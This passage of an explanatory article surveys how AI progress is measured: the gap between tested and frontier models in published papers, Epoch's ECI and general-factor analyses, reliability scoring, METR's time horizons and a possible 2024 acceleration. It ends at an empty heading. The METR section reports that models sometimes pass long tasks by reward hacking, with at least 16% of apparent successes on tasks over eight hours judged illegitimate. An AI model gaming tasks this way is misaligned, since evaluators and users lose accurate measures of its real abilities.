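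| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 180 days approximate the usual time from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. An earlier test date means a weaker frontier and a smaller gap, so the rule probably overstates the gap for journal articles (median 12.63). It may understate the gap for preprints (median 2.91), which authors can post soon after finishing their tests.

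The top row also gives a rough idea of the gap when a paper is published, which matters more to readers than the gap when the model was tested. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) similarly notes that findings can be partly out of date by the time they are published.

The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and had the other necessary data. This is the audit's only estimate that doesn't depend on assumed dates, but it covers just 6% of the papers, and they may not be typical. For example, 28% of medical papers stated their test date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Applying the 180-day rule to these 746 papers would help show whether their gap is smaller because their dates are known or because they are unusual papers. Until that is done, 10.45 is better read as the result of an assumption than as a direct measurement.

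Unnamed versions of ChatGPT add further uncertainty. The best model in 1,897 papers was listed only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. In 189 of these papers, the full text named the actual OpenAI model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 of those 189 and never made it too small. Leaving out every paper that mentions an unspecified ChatGPT reduces the overall median gap to 7.49. If each mention is instead taken to mean the best model then available in ChatGPT, including to paying users, the median falls to 2.21. The average gap still grows by about 4 points a year either way.

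The audit's main results also rely on one index, so Gringras and Salahshoor repeated them on two others. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks. The typical paper was behind the frontier on both, and the gap grew over time. The median gap on the Arena scale was 94 points, so users would prefer the frontier model's answer about 63% of the time. The result for weaker versions of a model held on the Arena scale, but the median difference was zero on the Artificial Analysis index.

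These checks make it less likely that the gap grows only because of how the ECI is scaled. They are not fully independent, since ECI and Arena scores correlate at 0.93 across the 53 models they share. The two alternative scales also cover only 64% and 55% of the papers. None of the three scales specifically measures medical or legal skill, so a model ten points behind the frontier model may be just as good at a particular paper's task.

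Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a study's conclusions are not necessarily wrong because it tested a model behind the frontier. They did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model, so they can't tell which conclusions would change. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to use weaker models than papers with positive ones. The gap between the tested model and the frontier was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers, a difference that could be due to chance.

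A model with a better overall score can still do worse on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. To find out whether a reported failure still occurs, someone has to run the same test on a current model and record the settings.

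## One frontier or several

Under the ECI's formula, a model with a higher value should score higher on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't always follow this pattern. It makes sense to speak of one frontier if the exceptions are small, but if they are large, there are several frontiers, which may move at different speeds.

### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying ability, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Even for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was 0.68.

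Factor analysis estimates how few underlying quantities could account for such a pattern. The analyst first rescales the tests so that each contributes one unit of variation between models, which gives three tests a total of three units. If the tests are unrelated, no combination of them captures more than one unit. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, their average captures 2.4 units, or 80% of the total. The related method of principal component analysis looks for the combinations that capture the most variation of any kind, whereas factor analysis counts only the variation that tests share. In both methods, the first factor is called a general factor if every test contributes to it in the same direction.

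A general factor need not reflect a single ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern from the idea that one mental capacity causes it. Computers sold in 2025 have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens than those sold in 1995, so these features correlate strongly across computers, even though different engineers improved each one. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at most things, so benchmarks with results from both 2019 and 2025 will rank the oldest and newest models in much the same order, whatever they test.

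### How many factors there are

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The second gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

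Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same size, a check called parallel analysis. Claudiness was borderline, and the remaining components were no larger than noise. Epoch also filled in missing scores using results from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still found recent Claude models ahead of their general ECI on software engineering, but the shortfall in maths had shrunk to less than about one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

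*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used only models with results on all 12 benchmarks in the study, so it did not need to fill in missing scores. The data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in July 2026 and covered 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The first component captured 79% of the variation (9.53 of 12 units), and the second captured 8% (0.91 units).

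The number of factors in these data depends on the rule for keeping them:

- Kaiser's rule keeps any component worth more than one test. The second falls short at 0.91, so the rule keeps one.
- Parallel analysis also keeps one, because a second component would have to exceed 1.57 to stand out from random data.
- The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a closer fit and penalises extra complexity, prefers four factors.

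Earlier counts of factors also vary. According to Zhu, Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks, while Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. The second group used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for the total variation explained. With 44 benchmarks, a component passes Kaiser's rule if it captures 2.3% of the variation, compared with 8.3% for 12 benchmarks. Adding benchmarks can therefore produce more factors even if the models are the same.

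Zhu also tested whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling bank customers' requests, measure something distinct. They did not form a factor of their own, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after Zhu adjusted for models' release dates. In a second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

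The two tests disagree because they set different thresholds. The structural test requires a second factor to capture more variation than random data would produce, which is difficult with only 96 configurations. The prediction test only requires errors to shrink slightly but consistently. A modest second ability could therefore fail the structural test and still improve the predictions.

However, the predictive result is weak evidence that economic ability is separate. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, and when predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors. The advantage appeared with linear methods but reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which made larger errors overall. Zhu's results support the narrower conclusion that a single average misses some information about the models.

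Release dates account for about half the variation in the first factor's scores. When Zhu removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop included zero. A general score may therefore be less informative for choosing between models released in the same month than its fit across several years suggests.

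Krakauer reports that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. Across four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a change. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if they were random.

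### Adding people to the scale

A single scale works even less well when it includes people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No pair of ECI values can put the person ahead on one test and the model ahead on the other. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed human results on Epoch's scale, but only by leaving out tests like ARC-AGI.

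In August 2026, the lab put those tests back and estimated four abilities for every test-taker instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The calculation includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
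|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since no current model has taken the main tests |

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the one-axis version. This is good evidence that one axis is too few for people and models together, but weaker evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs first produced different sets of axes. The runs produced the same axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new models usually improve on their predecessors.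 Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence.

The lead in science is also hard to interpret. Skilled generalists score 22% on the hardest version of GPQA, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Outscoring them, or even specialists tested outside their own narrow field, may reflect a model's recall more than its ability to do research.

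Other researchers start from theories of human ability and choose the dimensions in advance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten equally weighted areas. It gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage among the most serious weaknesses. Because the total is an average, a system could reach 90% while scoring zero in one area.

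Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose keeping the areas separate. They also list ten, including perception, learning and social cognition, and would report the percentage of adults a system outperforms in each. A system below the human median in even one area would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. Their profiles are of hypothetical systems because several areas, including attention and learning, still lack good tests.

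### What one axis gives and what it hides

A single axis works well for comparisons over several years, because the frontier has risen by tens of ECI points since 2023 and secondary differences such as Claudiness are small by comparison. One number also helps a buyer who needs a model for office work but has no results on that kind of task. The average of other benchmarks is then a good first guess, as Zhu's 77% indicates.

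How reliable that guess is on unfamiliar tasks depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark results would look much the same in both. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. In that world, a high ECI would be a poor guide to skills that nobody had trained or tested.

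The general index fails most clearly for specialist systems. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but it could not have attempted any of Epoch's benchmarks. Cybersecurity is a less extreme case. The general ECI hardly covers it, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a value on the cyber index but none on the general one, so anyone watching for dangerous hacking ability would have missed it by following only the general frontier.

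The mix of tests also affects the scores of models that appear on the index. For its maths index, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but estimates a model's capability from maths results alone. If a model had a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, adding many more maths tests to the general index would move its general ECI towards 160 without any change in the model. The domain indices can't show whether maths is advancing faster than software engineering, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall rate.

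Omitting a type of test can likewise make the models look more alike. None of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's main analysis involves images, because too few models had taken the leaderboard's only image benchmark. The strong general factor in that study is therefore not evidence about vision, one of the areas in which Epoch found that developers' models differ.

### Best performance and reliable performance

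A single set of tasks can also have more than one frontier, depending on how often a model has to succeed. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can let a model try a hundred times and keep a proof that works. A company that uses a model to process invoices without human review needs it to be right every time. The mathematician cares about the frontier of best performance, and the company about the frontier of reliable performance.

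*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same kind of task. At least three out of four people had solved the original version in each family.

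Eighteen models each answered every question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct. The reliability score is the chance that, when four of the six answers are drawn at random for each of a family's four versions, all 16 are correct. If a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24 for one family, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its reliability score is only 33%, because two out of three draws for the affected version include the wrong answer.

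| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their reliability scores averaged 86%. Reliability is the stricter measure, and it also separates models with nearly equal single-try accuracy. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try accuracy rose by one point and reliability by nine.

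The order also differs from the ECI's. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of that index, but here GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 ninth. If refusals and answers cut off by a length limit counted as correct, Fable 5.2 would score 76.9% and move up only one place.

Errors in this test are only partly random. If they were entirely random, a model with 97% single-try accuracy would get all 16 attempts right about 61% of the time. The top models do much better because their errors are concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was 97.9% when one correct answer in four was enough and 97.5% when all four had to be correct. Its four answers to nearly every question were either all right or all wrong, so asking again would seldom help.

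This weakens one of Kelly and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models solve almost every family at least once in 16 attempts. But a family counts as solved if the model answers any of its four versions correctly once. A model that always fails one version and passes the other three would therefore appear fully capable.

Misreading images accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent this. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its reliability rose by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. People, by contrast, were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and symbols (76%) in the larger set of draft questions. On the final questions, models scored 83% on vision and 98% on maths and symbols. Because the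 two sets of questions differ, only the order of the categories is comparable.

The results don't establish that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people, working without a calculator or other aids, solved 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, less than the top models' single-try accuracy. No person answered the same question repeatedly or tried all four versions, so the models' 86% can't be compared with a human figure. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions on which a group of mid-2026 models had made at least one error, so failure rates on everyday questions are probably lower.

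## METR's time horizon: the frontier in human working time

METR's time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The hours measure how hard the task is for people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. "Serial" excludes work that people could easily divide among themselves, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

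### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

METR first measured how long its tasks take people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without human timings, METR estimated the length itself.

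AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, human performance sets the pass mark. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

p(success) = σ(β[log *h* − log *t*])

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so its result is in hours.

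For example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.386, and the natural logarithm of 137/25, the ratio of the two horizons in minutes, is 1.701, so β is 1.386/1.701, or 0.815. With this β, the formula gives GPT-5's expected success rate on a task of any length. The tasks below are examples from the 2025 paper.

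| Task | Human time | GPT-5's expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in a molecular simulation's input files | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data to another format | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 26% |

These percentages are averages over tasks of the same length, and success rates on individual tasks can differ greatly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

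The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. By the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

The 50% horizon was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days over this period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

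In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its estimates for older models mostly fell, while those for newer ones rose.

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the 2026 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

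From this version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 is shorter still. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend. The average doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but METR reused the old results for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

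METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting and corrected it in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and METR then estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158).

The doubling time is nevertheless more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them all 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would not change the doubling time, because the ratio between any two horizons would still be correct.

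An error that grows with task length would change the trend. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which probably understates how long hard tasks take. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR also gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would have understated the longest times most, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

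### The ceiling at 16 hours

The 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. This was too few for the models that soon followed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra describes the test as nearly saturated and does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

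The intervals become so wide because METR can locate a horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. METR calculates each interval by drawing thousands of random samples from its tasks and results and refitting the curve to each one. If a model fails only a handful of the longest tasks, some samples will leave out most of those failures. The curve for such a sample may not fall to 50% until well beyond the length of the longest task in the set.

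Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what these tasks could measure. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The "at least" reflects a shortage of harder tasks. It is not a statistical minimum, since the interval extends well below 16 hours. From 8.5 to 55 hours is 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at one doubling every 129 days, so METR could tell that the model was very strong but could not place it on the trend to within several months.

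Models also sometimes pass long tasks by reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the work as intended. Metavert cites a METR finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. METR reviews suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon, so only the cases its reviewers miss inflate the published figures. But with so few long tasks, even a few missed cases could matter.

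METR then stopped adding models to the chart for several months. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran only 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR judged it roughly on trend, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic.

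The testers learned more about the model's limits from how it worked. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This was an expert judgement, and METR wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident in it.

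METR extended the task set in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

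"About a working week" is a rough figure from press reports, but it is still well above what most forecasters would have guessed from the old trend. In January, Cotra predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, which is roughly GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

Each attempt to time an expert on a week-long task takes a week of the expert's work, and many attempts produce no usable result. In the 2025 study, people failed in 272 of their 558 attempts at tasks that last a minute or more. As the frontier advances, METR therefore has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take, and errors in those estimates directly affect the horizon.

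### Whether the growth is exponential

On METR's chart, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a nearly straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially. The method doesn't force this result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR fits each model's curve without using its release date. The paper doesn't dispute the exponential growth. METR also tried fitting straight-line and hyperbolic growth to the horizons up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse than exponential growth.

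Lewis accepts that the hours have grown exponentially but doubts that capability has. He argues that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a model that improves by the same amount each year will show exponential growth in hours. For example, trying every code on a combination lock takes ten times as long with each extra digit. If a machine can handle one more digit each year, its steady progress in digits will appear as exponential growth in hours.

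Lewis illustrates the problem with Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719 minutes. The models were released two and a half months apart, but the 426-minute increase between them is larger than the entire increase from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so progress looks explosive on a chart in hours. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, and looks like a fairly large step in a steady climb.

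Nguyen and Fithian provide some evidence for choosing between these readings. They estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI from the results of 26 models, and compared this with the logarithm of the time people took. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, so each doubling of human time added about the same amount of difficulty. But it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve with this flat stretch was also more accurate than METR's straight line at predicting results left out of the fit.

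GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so some of the growth in time horizon between them required little extra ability. This is one reason to be cautious about an apparent speed-up in 2024.

For long tasks, the evidence favours reading the chart in doublings. It does not show that doublings form an interval scale, because Nguyen and Fithian measure difficulty by the log-odds of success, and Lewis's objection to the ECI applies to that scale too. Nguyen and Fithian's result is also weak evidence about week-long tasks, since hardly any of the 228 tasks are that long. "Exponential progress" therefore accurately describes the length of the tasks that models can complete, but it is unproven for capability more broadly.

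Some forecasts don't need an interval scale. For example, we can predict when models will complete month-long tasks by extending the trend line in hours. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon would pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 is about two doublings short of one month. At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier would reach it around mid-2027.

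### What the hours mean in other work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people whose times METR uses start with no knowledge of the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. A month-long horizon on these tasks therefore would not mean that AI could do any job for a month.

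People who know a project finish tasks in it much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model with a two-hour horizon could handle work that takes an experienced maintainer only about 7 to 24 minutes.

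Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The horizons generally grew at similar rates, but their lengths varied widely. The data for many benchmarks were weaker than for the software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might complete tasks that take people a day in one field but only tasks that take them minutes in another.

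Critics object that even the software tasks are too tidy. METR rated them for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. It argues that this should have been the headline result because these tasks are the most like real work. The low success rate is a good reason not to treat the published hours as a forecast of how models will perform in an office. It is a weaker objection to the trend, since Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks.

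The November update tested work that depends more on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which is easier to apply when a program can check the answer. If that explanation is right, the horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling while judgement improves much more slowly.

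Naam makes a similar argument from companies' internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. For recent models, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these horizons were extrapolated from ECI scores, not measured by METR, so the ratios reflect any error in the conversion as well as the real difference between test tasks and everyday research.

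If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would trail the chart by a year and a half at the November pace. But Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how quickly AI can take over research. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether it will continue.

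## Did the frontier speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. Three-year forecasts based on these two rates would differ by 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The estimate depends on how Epoch built the series of record scores. It also assumes that the index measured the same thing before and after 2024, which Lewis disputes.

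### Where the line bends

Epoch went through 149 models in order of release and kept each one that beat all earlier models. This left 17 records in four years. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet, trying 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The date with the smallest total squared error was 8 April 2024. The two joined lines fitted better than a single straight line, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. When Epoch repeated the comparison on random resamples of the records, the single line scored better about 20% of the time under the stricter of two common penalties.

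The uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and from 13 to 18 after it, and the pace may have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The bend could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Only six of the 17 records came before it, and four of those six appeared within a little over three months, in the winter of 2021–22. These early models had also taken few of the tests, which makes their scores less certain. GPT-3.5, for example, has an ECI of 118.6 with an interval from 104 to 122. Epoch reports that excluding the models from before 2023 does not change its conclusions much.

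In a later analysis with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate lines through the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. These figures compare two kinds of model instead of two periods, and they start with GPT-4 in March 2023, so they don't simply update the earlier 15 and 8.

The separate lines for reasoning models and other models help explain why the bend falls in April 2024, although OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. On that day, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at about 132.6, so the trend jumps by 4.7 points. Two lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, so they have to start rising faster before September to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early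 February 2024. The method could therefore put a bend in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

Some signs, though, point to a change before September. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best model was Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. Over the next twelve months, the record for models without reasoning rose 11 points to 137.6. The slow average of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, as a straight line through the other nine records rises by almost 11 points a year. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large leap that other companies needed a year to match. If not, either models without reasoning also began to improve faster in early 2024, or new tests made it look as if they had.

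The choice of baseline affects how fast progress must be to trigger a warning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a warning threshold for any model that makes AI progress at least five times as fast as its trend for at least three months. That would require a rise of 10 ECI points in three months if the baseline is 8 points a year, and almost 19 if it is 15. The proposal fits a separate trend to each company, so its actual thresholds would differ. It recommends fixing the baseline years in advance, because a baseline updated with new data would rise with any gradual acceleration, and progress might never cross the threshold.

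### Four ways to build a frontier series

Companies now set records more often. Epoch's September data contain five overall records in the 18 months before the first reasoning models were released, and 13 in the 21 months starting with their release. More frequent records don't necessarily mean faster progress.

The following invented example has two companies, Ada and Bell. Ada's capability rises by one point a month throughout, but in the second year Ada also releases small updates.

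| Month | Model | Score | New record? | Named release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ada 1 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Ada 2 | 112 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Ada 2.1 | 115 | Yes | No |
| 18 | Ada 2.2 | 118 | Yes | No |
| 20 | Bell 1 | 116 | No | Yes |
| 21 | Ada 2.3 | 121 | Yes | No |
| 24 | Ada 3 | 124 | Yes | Yes |

An analyst could turn this table into a series in four ways:

- **Each new record** gives six points: 100, 112, 115, 118, 121 and 124.
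- **Named releases** gives four: 100, 112, 116 and 124. It skips the small updates but includes Bell 1, which never held the record.
- **Daily maximum** gives a value for every day, equal to the best score so far. It stays at 100 for the whole first year and then jumps to 112.
- **Daily interpolation** also gives a value for every day, but joins each record to the next with a straight line. Halfway through the first year it stands at 106.

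The daily maximum makes Ada appear to improve faster than it does. The maximum averages 100 in the first year and 116.5 in the second, a rise of 16.5 points. Without the three updates, Bell 1 would hold the record from month 20 to month 24, the second-year average would be 113.3 and the rise would be 13.3. Frequent releases shorten the periods when the series is flat, which raises its average even though Ada improves no faster. Daily interpolation averages 106 in the first year and 118 in the second, which gives the correct rise of 12.

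In the record series, all six points lie on the correct line, but the series counts each release as one data point, so months with more releases have more influence. Suppose an analyst tests whether a straight line or an accelerating curve better forecasts the next six months. The straight line is off by 1 point in the first three months and the accelerating curve by 4. In the last three months, the straight line is off by 3 points and the curve by 1.

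If one model comes out in each half, the straight line fits better, with a root-mean-square error (an average that gives large misses more weight) of 2.2 points against 2.9. Suppose the company instead splits the second model into nine small releases, and each curve misses each release by as much as it missed the single model. The frontier follows the same path, but the accelerating curve now fits better, with an error of 1.6 points against 2.9, because nine of the ten data points come from the second half, where it is more accurate.

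### Eight curves and four measures

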